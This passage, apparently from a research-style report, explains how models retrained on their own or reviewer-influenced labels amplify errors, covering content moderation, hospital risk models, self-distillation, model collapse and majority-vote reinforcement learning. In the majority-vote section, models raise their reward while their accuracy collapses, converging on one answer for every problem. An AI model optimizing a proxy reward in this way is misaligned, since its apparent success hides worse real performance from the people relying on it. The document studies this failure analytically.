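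3. Before a case enters the library, developers give it a similarity threshold, which they choose by testing it on posts already labeled safe or violating. Cases with only implicit signs of risk get higher thresholds, so they affect only very similar posts.
4. When a new post arrives, one model extracts its suspicious passages, main claim, topic and style. Another converts these into a list of numbers, and software retrieves the 16 library cases with the most similar lists.
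5. Each retrieved case that meets its own threshold casts one vote for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, a person reviews the post.

The main advantage is that moderators can correct the system by relabeling cases, without retraining a model. Lu and colleagues tested this with a policy change that altered the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. They measured recall, the share of posts at each risk level that a system labels correctly, averaged over the four levels. CaseLaw's recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. The correct labels came from 20 senior moderators working under the same 95% rule, so the scores measure agreement with those moderators. They show that CaseLaw can follow a new ruling quickly once moderators have made it.

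### What the 95% rule lets through

Lu and colleagues state that agreement in a reviewed batch measures "annotation consistency rather than model accuracy". Checking agreement can still catch careless work. If two moderators each make careless errors independently on 5% of posts, they will agree on only about 90%, and the batch will fail. To pass, each would need an error rate of no more than about 2.5%. The audit of logged cases can also catch a batch with many system mistakes that moderators recognize.

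Checking whether moderators agree cannot catch a misreading that they share. The policy change in the experiment exempted posts that only give legal information. Suppose such posts make up 10% of a batch, and every moderator overlooks the exemption and marks them as risky. If each moderator also slips at random on 1% of posts, two moderators will agree on about 98% of labels and the batch will pass, even though only about 89% of the labels are correct.

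The rule can also let through errors that the auditors do notice. Suppose they know about the exemption, but the system has mislabeled every legal-information post, and such posts make up 4% of the log. The auditors disagree with all those labels and accept the rest, so agreement is 96% and the batch qualifies. Unless someone acts on the pattern, the mislabeled posts outside the sample become precedents. A separate pass mark for each type of post would prevent this, but only for types someone had thought to separate.

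Repeating the review until a batch passes may lead moderators who disagree to settle on the more common reading rather than the correct one, and the final agreement rate would be the same either way. The audit also requires moderators to judge logged posts afresh, and they may lean toward the recorded label if they can see it.

Voting gives CaseLaw some protection that a matching bank lacks, because correct precedents can outvote a wrong one. Suppose a new post about legal rights has eight qualifying precedents, five correctly marked safe and three wrongly marked high risk. The post stays up. If three more wrong cases enter the library and qualify, the vote is six to five for high risk. The system then logs the new post with the wrong label, and if the auditors make the same mistake, that post can become a precedent too.

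Lu and colleagues recognize part of this danger. They warn that many nearly identical cases can "amplify correlated annotation errors" and recommend admitting cases that differ from one another. When near-duplicates made up 75% of the library, CaseLaw's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. This result supports keeping duplicates out, but the experiment did not deliberately add wrong rulings, so it does not measure how far one would spread.

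### Other uses of past rulings

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen et al., 2024) describes a system that Meta researchers built to screen prompts to generative AI. For each prompt, it retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and a fine-tuned language model makes the decision. Because the system always retrieves two of each, a cluster of wrong rulings on one side cannot sway the decision simply by outnumbering the examples on the other.

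Class-RAG's performance still depends heavily on its stored examples. On one dataset unlike its training data, it scored 0.229 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding examples from that dataset to the library raised the score to 0.791 without retraining. Developers can make such changes within minutes to hours, so they can fix a known error quickly, but a mistaken entry can take effect just as fast. Training adds another risk, because a larger model receives each prompt with its label and writes reasoning for the classifier to learn from. If the label is wrong, the larger model may well write a plausible justification for it.

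*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for Reddit communities that uses past rulings to find cases on which moderators are likely to disagree. It predicts from moderation logs how each member of a team would rule, and recommends a panel vote when a split is likely. In two earlier studies, pairs of Reddit moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments. On a public dataset of toxic comments, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. In a smaller test, where crowdworkers applied a real Reddit rule, reaching that level of consistency required sending 60% of cases to panels.

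Greater consistency helps only if most of the team reads the rule correctly. If four-fifths of a large team do, a randomly chosen moderator will be right 80% of the time, and the majority of a three-person panel about 90%. If only one-fifth do, using a panel lowers the chance of a correct decision from 20% to about 10%. If everyone misreads the rule in the same way, the logs contain no disagreement from which to predict a split, so Venire has no basis for recommending a panel.

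### Appeals reveal one kind of error

Moderation reverses the pattern in lending, where lenders discover wrong approvals but not wrong rejections. The author of a wrongly removed post has a reason to appeal, but the platform learns that it wrongly kept a post only if someone reports it. A threat shared among people who approve of it may never be reported. An image mistakenly placed in an "ignore" bank is also hard to discover, because its author has no reason to object.

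This imbalance can affect retraining. Suppose a model wrongly removes 100 posts and wrongly keeps another 100. Thirty authors appeal successfully, and reviewers take down five of the wrongly kept posts after users report them. If developers add these 35 corrections to the training data, six in seven will push the next model toward keeping posts. Appeals will probably fall, and the company may conclude that the new model is more accurate even if it misses more violations.

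For less severe violations, Meta now relies more on someone reporting a problem before it acts, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*. The change was part of an effort to reduce wrongful removals. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes.

A platform can look for posts it wrongly kept by having reviewers label a sample of content, as Meta does to estimate how common violations are. But the result depends on how the reviewers read the policy. A later Meta report, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, showed increases in nudity, graphic violence and, on Facebook, bullying. Meta attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labeled the samples.

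### Language models as moderators in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Meta began using large language models to take posts out of human review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. This saves work but creates selective labels, because no reviewer rules on those posts.

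Meta also wrote that the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. Such a claim needs a reference answer that is better than an ordinary reviewer's decision. One can exist for celebrity impersonation, because investigators can check whether an account belongs to a celebrity. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a test on celebrity impersonation in which the latest models beat both the existing automation and human review. This result is weak evidence about how well the models judge whether a post counts as praise, which is a matter of interpretation.

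By mid-2026, language models had replaced half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For some types of content, Meta expected them to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks by the end of the year.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still set the policies, train the models, check their performance and make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account. An appeal over a single post is more useful for finding errors if the second decision is independent of the first. The 210 successful appeals over the cartoon were evidence of an error because reviewers had disagreed with the decision stored in the bank. If a platform used the same model to remove posts and decide appeals, the model would probably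 repeat many of its mistakes, so a low success rate for appeals would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

Meta now publishes more about its errors than it did when the Board examined the cartoon. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 notes that the company began releasing data the year before on its global enforcement precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct. A platform can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations, so readers also need an estimate of how many violations stay up.

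## When staff act on the model's output

Many institutions have a person review a model's output before anything happens, but this doesn't always keep the model from training on its own answers. The output can still affect the labels in two ways. A moderator may accept the model's verdict on a post and record it as their own ruling, even if it is wrong. Or a doctor may withhold treatment after reading a forecast that a patient will die, and the patient then dies. That label is correct, but the patient might have lived with treatment.

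When a prediction matches its label in the training data, the model may have been right, or staff may have made the prediction come true by acting on it. A mismatch is ambiguous too. If a model warns of danger and the patient recovers, the warning may have been false, or it may have prompted the treatment that saved the patient. To tell these cases apart, developers need to know what staff did after they saw the output. Most of the research on this comes from medicine.

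### A simulated hospital

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the loop with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. Each update of the model went as follows:

1. The current model predicts whether each patient in a new batch will die.
2. Where it wrongly predicts death, a weighted coin toss decides whether the label changes from "survived" to "died". The weight represents the clinicians' trust in the model, and 100% is blind trust.
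3. Developers update the model on the resulting labels.
4. They reset its cutoff to restore a fixed false positive rate, such as 20%. This is the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death.
5. They test the model on patients whose labels it never influenced.

The simulation is meant to represent a doctor who moves a patient to palliative care because of a wrong forecast, and the patient dies as a result. But it only changes labels and treats the original ones as correct, so it describes equally well a clinician who copies a wrong answer into the patient's file.

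With blind trust, the false positive rate kept rising over successive updates. A simplified example shows why resetting the cutoff doesn't help. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive and the model flags 180 of them, or 20%. The file now lists those 180 as deaths, so the model appears to have no false positives. Developers who trust the file will loosen the cutoff until the model flags 20% of the 720 patients still listed as survivors, or 144 more people. The true rate is then 36%, and after another round it is 49%. The rate rose more slowly in the simulation because developers set the cutoff using both the new labels and the original training data.

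For a logistic regression model, AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while the false positive rate climbed. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, and only the cutoff had moved, so a hospital that monitored AUC alone would have missed the change. More flexible models also lost some of their ranking ability. With feedback, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did worse when updated yearly than when trained once on data up to 1997, although yearly updates were clearly better without feedback.

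Lower trust slowed the rise considerably. The clinicians' own false positive rate, which ranged from 1% to 20% across simulations, mattered much less than the model's. Another version let trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest. The random forest's cutoff rose so quickly that it produced fewer false alarms on the original training patients, so the simulated clinicians trusted it more. Even this version was optimistic, because it based trust on uncorrupted labels that real clinicians would not have.

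### Which countermeasures helped

A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), uses the name *error amplification* for the process in which a model gets worse because developers update it on labels corrupted by its own mistakes. The term does not cover cases where a correct warning leads staff to prevent the harm. In most experiments, the paper assumed that every false positive became a label. It also added datasets on income and credit risk.

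Keeping old data helped in both studies. In the first, refitting on the past year's data alone was among the worst methods, although it is good practice when a hospital's record system has just changed. In the second, more frequent updates did more damage if developers discarded older cases, but made little difference if they kept all their data.

Starting with fewer false alarms also helped. On the hospital data, the cutoff with the best initial F1 score had a false positive rate of 19%, but a stricter cutoff with a rate of 9% gave better results on average after 2002. When the initial rate was 20%, large neural networks deteriorated faster than logistic regression because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard regularization slowed this deterioration substantially.

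On the hospital data, the most effective remedy in both studies was to update the model without any of the patients it had flagged. In the first study, this worked almost as well as removing all the wrong labels and no others. The drawback, familiar from lending, is that the hospital learns nothing new about the patients the model rates as most at risk. The results may also overstate the method's benefit, because dropping these patients raised AUC on this dataset even without feedback.

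Attempts to find the individual wrong labels mostly failed. On the income data, three methods could find random labeling errors but were worse at finding errors that came from the model. On the credit data, none of them found the model's errors better than chance.

When simulated reviewers corrected half the errors of a model with a 20% false positive rate, it deteriorated less than a model that began at 10% and had no corrections. But the simulated reviewers caught errors at random, unlike real reviewers.

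### What reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Participants caught 82% of misspellings, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to spot.

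Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made unaided. Review removed most of the slips but left most of the misreadings of the rules, and a retrained model will learn a misreading that recurs across many cases.

Participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with favorable attitudes toward AI missed more errors than skeptics did.

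Suggestions can also change how good a model appears to be. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or by Llama, an open model from Meta.

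| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's F1 score against the human labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labeled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

Neither model changed between the two columns, but a team that used the assisted labels as its reference would report a much better model, and an analyst would conclude that data was a common motive for vaccination instead of a rare one. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five annotators also rose, from 8% to as much as 38%. This agreement rose because the annotators had all seen the same suggestions, yet researchers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign of reliability.

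Because the task was subjective, the suggestions may have improved some labels, but Schroeder and colleagues had no ground truth to check this against. The two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, which suggests that they applied the labels similarly to each other and differently from people. Annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster but reported more confidence. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and a newer model might deserve more of the annotators' trust.

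Expertise only partly protects staff from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures may not apply in a real clinic. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level reached without advice.

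### Forecasts that bring about the outcome

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that when staff act on a forecast and change the outcome, the usual checks may miss the resulting harm.

Their hypothetical hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumor. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, while in the example slow-growing ones do not respond at all. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the results might be:

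| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: survive six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: survive six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy takes away 20 patients' chance of surviving six months and helps nobody live longer. Yet it has improved the model's *discrimination*, its ability to rank cases by risk, by widening the gap between the two groups.

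A rise in AUC can also accompany a benefit. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and the treatment worked for patients with a good outlook, treating them would save lives and widen the gap in survival between them and other patients. A fall in AUC can accompany a benefit too, when a hospital starts treating high-risk patients and their results catch up with everyone else's. To interpret the change, a hospital has to know whom it treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

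Calibration is more revealing. In the example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 40% chance of survival, and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it made no difference to outcomes. Calibration before deployment means that each group's prediction equals its outcome rate under the old policy, and calibration afterwards means that it also equals the rate under the new one, so the two rates must be the same. The difference between them is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment, so one of those must be zero in every group.

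The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature, a yes-or-no treatment, and an old policy of treating everyone or no one. It also assumes that the new policy treats the two groups differently and that the mix of patients stays the same. With more features, patients with the same score might respond differently to treatment, and a policy that saved ten of them but caused ten others to die would leave calibration unchanged.

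Retraining also removes the warning. If the hospital refits its model after the change, the new model will predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, and 20% of them will survive. The model will be calibrated and performatively stable, and its forecast will seem to justify withholding the treatment. This is consistent with the theorem, because the training data already reflect the harmful policy and the new model changes nothing.

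### Warnings that prevent the outcome

Medical warnings are usually meant to prevent the outcome they predict. A model predicts that a patient is in danger, doctors intervene, and the patient is fine. If developers retrain on that outcome without accounting for the intervention, the next model learns to classify such patients as safe.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a risk score for emergency hospital admission. The first score shows that a certain drug raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it and admissions fall. Developers then fit a new score using patient details recorded before the doctors acted and outcomes recorded afterwards. The data list these patients as taking the drug, yet few were admitted, so the new score underestimates the drug's danger. If it replaces the old score, doctors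 may start prescribing the drug again.

In the general setup, each round begins with new patients. The current score guides interventions, which are larger for patients with higher scores. Developers then fit a new score to that round's data alone, using patients' details from before the intervention and their outcomes after it, and replace the old score with the new one. Liley and colleagues call this *naive updating*. They assume that every new score fits its data perfectly, so poor modeling causes none of the trouble.

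A higher score now leads to a lower score in the next round, which in Hardt's terms is negative feedback. Exactly one score leads to the same score in the next round. If, near that score, an extra point of predicted risk lowers the next score by a point or more, the scores do not converge unless they start exactly there, and they tend toward alternating between two values. If an extra point lowers the next score by less than a point throughout the range, the scores converge.

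A simple example of the switching uses a treatment cutoff. Suppose patients of a certain type have a 50% risk of illness without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 50%, so doctors treat these patients and 10% fall ill. The second model, trained on those outcomes, predicts 10%, so doctors don't treat them and 50% fall ill. The third model predicts 50% again. Each prediction matches the illness rate from the previous round but not from the round in which doctors use it.

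Convergence brings a different problem. Suppose these patients would face a 50% risk without care, and each point of predicted risk prompts enough care to remove half a point of real risk. Their score then settles at 33%. This is an accurate forecast of their risk with the care that doctors give in response to that score, so a patient who only wants to know what to expect could rely on it. But it understates the risk they would face without care. Liley and colleagues show that even scores that converge do not generally lead to the fewest bad outcomes for a given budget.

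They also prove that a better method of fitting scores can measure as worse once interventions have begun, so a hospital might reject an improvement. As remedies, they suggest modeling the interventions explicitly, specifying them directly, or keeping a holdout set of patients without scores.

A hospital may face both problems at once. Copied false alarms add positive labels among the patients the model flags, while successful treatment removes such labels. Adam and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a hospital could detect the loop they described by checking whether the model catches a larger share of recorded deaths after deployment than before. But lives saved by the model's correct warnings would lower that share and could hide the copied errors.

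### Judging before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer can correct many of a model's errors without stopping the next model from repeating them. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and misreads a rule on the other 100, which are all of one type. A reviewer who sees its answers catches 31 of the 100 errors, the rate at which Beck's participants caught mistakes about rules, and changes nothing else. The labels are now 93.1% correct, up from the model's 90%, and they agree with the model on 96.9% of cases. But 69 of the 100 labels for the misread type are still wrong. A new model that learns the most common answer for each type from these labels will get all 100 wrong again, and so will the one after it if the reviewer's habits stay the same.

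Now suppose the reviewer works without seeing the model's answers and makes random mistakes on 10% of cases of every type. These labels are less accurate overall, at 90%, but 90 of the 100 labels for the misread type are right. The next model can learn the rule from them because, with enough cases, random mistakes largely cancel out. This works only if the reviewer does not also misread the rule.

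Some annotation projects build in this separation. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators see a language model's answers only after making their own first judgment. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows reviewers two conflicting outputs so they have no single suggestion to accept, but this doesn't help when both outputs contain the same mistake. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), by contrast, two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 passages and agreed with it 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried blind labeling, but went back to having the annotators correct the model's output for the next 160 passages.

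Adam and colleagues recommend that hospitals record a clinician's opinion before the prediction appears and again immediately afterwards, so that the difference shows the model's influence. They consider this practical only for a random fraction of patients, because it interrupts clinicians' work. If the prediction changes a patient's treatment, the first opinion cannot show whether the patient would have lived without that change.

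## Models trained on their own answers

Some training methods leave out the reviewer: a model answers a set of cases, and developers train the next model on those answers. In *self-distillation*, the next model has the same design and learns to reproduce the first model's exact outputs. If the first gives a transaction a 70% chance of being fraud, the second learns to output 70%. In pseudo-labeling, which lenders use in self-learning, developers keep only the most likely answer, so the same transaction enters the training data simply as fraud.

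Neither method adds any information about the cases, yet self-distillation often improves accuracy. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) explained why in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. Fitting a model with a regularization penalty shrinks every pattern in the labels, but it shrinks patterns shared by many similar cases only slightly and patterns peculiar to a few cases a lot. If the penalty λ stays the same, each fit multiplies a pattern by *d*/(*d* + λ), where *d* measures how strongly the training inputs support that pattern. Refitting on the model's own outputs applies the same factor again.

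Suppose the labels contain a real, broad pattern of size 1 and a fine pattern of size 0.6 that is random labeling noise. Each fit keeps 90% of the broad pattern and 50% of the noise.

| Fit | Broad pattern (truth: 1) | Fine pattern (truth: 0) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, on the original labels | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| Second, on the first model's outputs | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.059 |
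| Third | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.079 |
| Fourth | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.120 |

The second fit removes more noise than signal, but later fits remove mostly signal because little noise is left. Mobahi and colleagues likewise concluded that a few rounds can reduce overfitting and that further rounds cause underfitting. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, showed that mixing the original labels back in at each round weakens this effect. If the original labels have half the weight in the example, the two patterns settle at 0.82 and 0.20 instead of shrinking to zero.

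The shrinkage depends on how broad a pattern is, not on whether it is correct. If moderators overlook an exemption for a whole class of posts, their mistake is also a broad pattern, and it survives about as well as a correct one. Self-distillation can therefore clean up random mistakes in a historical record while leaving most of the institutional error in place.

### Keeping only the likeliest answer

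Pseudo-labeling discards the model's uncertainty, which can distort the data even when the model is as accurate as possible. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female health workers that do not show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the human labels are "nurse". The most accurate policy is to answer "nurse" every time, which matches the human labels 67% of the time but adds only "nurse" labels to the next dataset. Labeling a random two-thirds of the photographs "nurse" and the rest "doctor" would preserve the proportions but match the human labels only 56% of the time.

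Wrong pseudo-labels also tend to reinforce themselves, as with the self-employed loan applicants, because a model that trains on its own mistake becomes more confident in it. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2020) call this *confirmation bias* in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. Among other remedies, they recommend including a minimum number of human-labeled cases in every training batch.

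### Mixing human and model-written labels

How many human labels does it take to contain the damage? In Taori and Hashimoto's setup, developers start with human-labeled data. Each round they add *m* new cases labeled by people and *k* labeled by the current model, then train a new model on everything collected so far. The researchers track one statistic, such as the share of women labeled as nurses, and define bias as its distance from the share in the original human labels. If each new model departs from its own training data by at most δ on this statistic, they prove that the bias never exceeds

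((*m* + *k*)/*m*) × δ

however many rounds the developers run. Suppose *m* is 20, *k* is 80 and every model exaggerates its training data by one percentage point. Call the bias of the accumulated data *B*. New human labels have a bias of 0 and new model labels a bias of *B* + 1, so the data stop changing when *B* = 0.8 × (*B* + 1), which gives 4 points. The model is one point worse than its data, at 5 points, or 5δ. With equal numbers of human and model labels the limit is 2δ, and with no human labels there is no limit.

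The proof assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, that new human labels follow the same pattern as the old ones, and that δ does not grow with the dataset. It also measures bias relative to the human labels, so any error that people make consistently counts as zero bias.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. In the first, half of the images to classify were dogs. Over 90 rounds in which the model labeled 80% of the new images, the share of images it classified as dogs rose by 0.8 points, well within the bound. Its accuracy also rose, by 1.6 points, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the shift toward dogs.

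The second task was to describe people's activities in photographs. In activities where people had labeled about 70% of the subjects as female, the first model gave that label to 90%. With δ at 20 points, the bound for 80% model labels is 100 points, so any result would satisfy it. After 16 rounds the model labeled 97% as female, and even with equal numbers of human and model labels it labeled 95% as female.

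The third task was to complete sentences, and the result depended on how the model chose its words. When it drew them roughly in proportion to their probability, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a symptom of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the calculated bound. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires δ to be the largest error the training method would make on any labeling of the same inputs. A developer who estimates δ from the first model alone, as the researchers did, can therefore calculate a bound that is too low.

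Hardt studied the same kind of mixture for language models but assumed unlimited data and a model that matches its training data exactly, so that δ is zero. Each round then multiplies the model's distance from the real data by the share of the new training set that the model wrote. If that share is 80%, 11% of the initial error remains after ten rounds. The error shrinks more slowly if developers keep all their old data, because the old errors stay in the pool. If they start with 100 cases and add 20 real and 80 model-written ones each round, 66% of the initial error remains after ten rounds.

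The share of real data can decline over time and the initial error will still be corrected, provided the decline is not too fast. If the share starts at 20% and halves every round, about 65% of the initial error is permanent. With no real data, the model does not change, like the model whose reviewers approve every score.

Finite samples change that last result. Suppose a model gives a rare but correct answer 1% of the time, and developers train its successor on 100 of its outputs. The rare answer has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them, in which case a successor that copies the observed frequencies will never produce it. Common answers drift too. If two answers each start at 50%, their shares will typically move by about five points in the first round, in a random direction, and one answer will eventually disappear. Real data can bring lost answers back. Keeping all the old data makes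 each new batch matter less, so the shares settle at a random value, as they do in the policing urn when crime rates are equal. Hardt cites research on this kind of loss, often called *model collapse*, and other studies in which fresh or accumulated real data prevented it.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the attempt matches a known answer. When there is no known answer, developers can have the model attempt the problem several times and reward the attempts that gave the most common answer. *Test-time reinforcement learning* applies this method to the very questions the model is supposed to answer.

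Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, analyze a standard version. With invented answers, one update looks like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 15. Five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9.
2. The majority answer is 12, so the five solutions that end in 12 receive a reward of 1 and the other three receive 0.
3. The software subtracts the average reward, 0.625, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.484. The five solutions now score +0.77 and the other three −1.29.
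4. Training changes the model's parameters to make every token (word or word fragment) in the five solutions more likely, and every token in the other three less likely.

The update has penalized both correct solutions. The next time the model attempts this problem, 12 will probably win by a larger margin. Once all eight solutions agree, every reward equals the average, so the scores are zero and the votes on this problem no longer change the model.

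Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that dividing by the standard deviation makes weak majorities especially risky. The fewer solutions agree on the winning answer, the higher each of them scores. If only two of the eight agree and the rest all differ, each of the two scores +1.73, more than twice as much as in the example.

The damage can spread from one problem to another. Some of the parameters that make the model answer 12 are shared across all problems, so an answer that often wins becomes more likely on every problem and then wins even more often. In a simplified model of the process, Ye and colleagues prove that giving one answer to every question is a stable end point. They also explain why the reasoning can stay intact while the answer goes wrong. Training normally includes a penalty for departing from the original model. This penalty adds up token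 by token, so changing a short answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing a long argument.

### Two collapses

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The maximum appears to be 2, with one point for agreeing with the majority and one for a readable format. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model was answering 1 to almost every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. In one output from this kind of training, the model correctly worked out two numbers and added them to get −5/3, but gave 1 as its final answer.

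Using a stronger model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on 30 difficult problems from a US mathematics competition. The share of solutions that gave the most common answer to each problem climbed toward 100%, but that answer was almost always wrong, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. The drop was small because accuracy had started at only 0.8%. The run is still a clear case of drift toward self-consistency, because the solutions came to agree almost completely without becoming more accurate.

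Taking more samples does not solve this. Wang and colleagues separate two reasons why a majority can be wrong: the sample may be unlucky, or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. Larger samples help only with bad luck. Suppose a problem has two possible answers:

| Chance that one solution is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 98% |
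| 40% | 27% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of distillation to this kind of training. Under the bound, the model's true loss is at most the sum of its loss on the pseudo-labels, the share of problems on which its most common answer is wrong, and terms that shrink with more data or more samples. More data or samples do not shrink the share of problems with a wrong most common answer. They add that nobody can generally identify those problems without outside supervision, since a wrong answer can take as large a share of the samples as a correct one.

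### Why majority-vote training often works

Training a model on its own majority-vote answers often recovers most of the improvement it would get from correct answers, which would be surprising if every wrong majority reinforced itself. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that batching explains this result. Each update combines hundreds of problems, and a single problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of the wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. The combined effect of 100 errors of equal size is 100 times that of one error if they all push the same way, but only about 10 times if their directions are unrelated.

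To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the update that different rewards would produce from the same solutions. They compared its direction with that of the update from correct answers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. These are results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any training:

| Source of the rewards | Share of rewards that were wrong | Direction compared with correct answers |
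|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, with errors that depend on length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Correct answers, with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, with errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

(The value above 1 reflects sampling error.) In the last three rows, the researchers marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. With a fifth of the rewards wrong, the direction was unchanged when the errors were random but ruined when they followed a rule. Majority voting did as well as correct answers on all five models they tested, because its mistakes on different problems were almost unrelated.

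Information can therefore pass between problems. Wilson and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 20 updates and tested it on 134 hard problems outside its training set. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. Training corrected 13 of those, about three times as many as expected by chance. On a broader set of 500 problems, the accuracy of a single solution rose by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for training on correct answers. The accuracy of the majority of 64 solutions rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. Training helped mostly by making the model give its majority answer more reliably, and much less by improving that answer.

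These findings are compatible with the two collapses. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when one misconception affects many problems, or when training returns to the same problems until the errors add up. Their own run was short, with 256 problems per update drawn from about 29,000, but the errors from successive updates still tended slightly to point the same way. Ye and colleagues normally made six passes over their problems, and Wang and colleagues made 240 passes over their 30. A model that answers 1 to everything also makes the same error on every problem whose answer isn't 1.

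Institutional error is systematic by definition, so it resembles the length rule more than the random errors. A model that has learned from moderators to overlook an exemption will tend to overlook it in every post where it applies. The encouraging results for mathematics may not hold for such a model, and none of these experiments tested one.

### Remedies and outside information

A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, distinguishes rewards that come from the model itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers, from rewards that depend on something external, such as the result of running a program. They warn that rewards less dependent on independent evidence are more vulnerable to correlated errors and to exploitation by the model in training. This distinction is also useful for comparing remedies.

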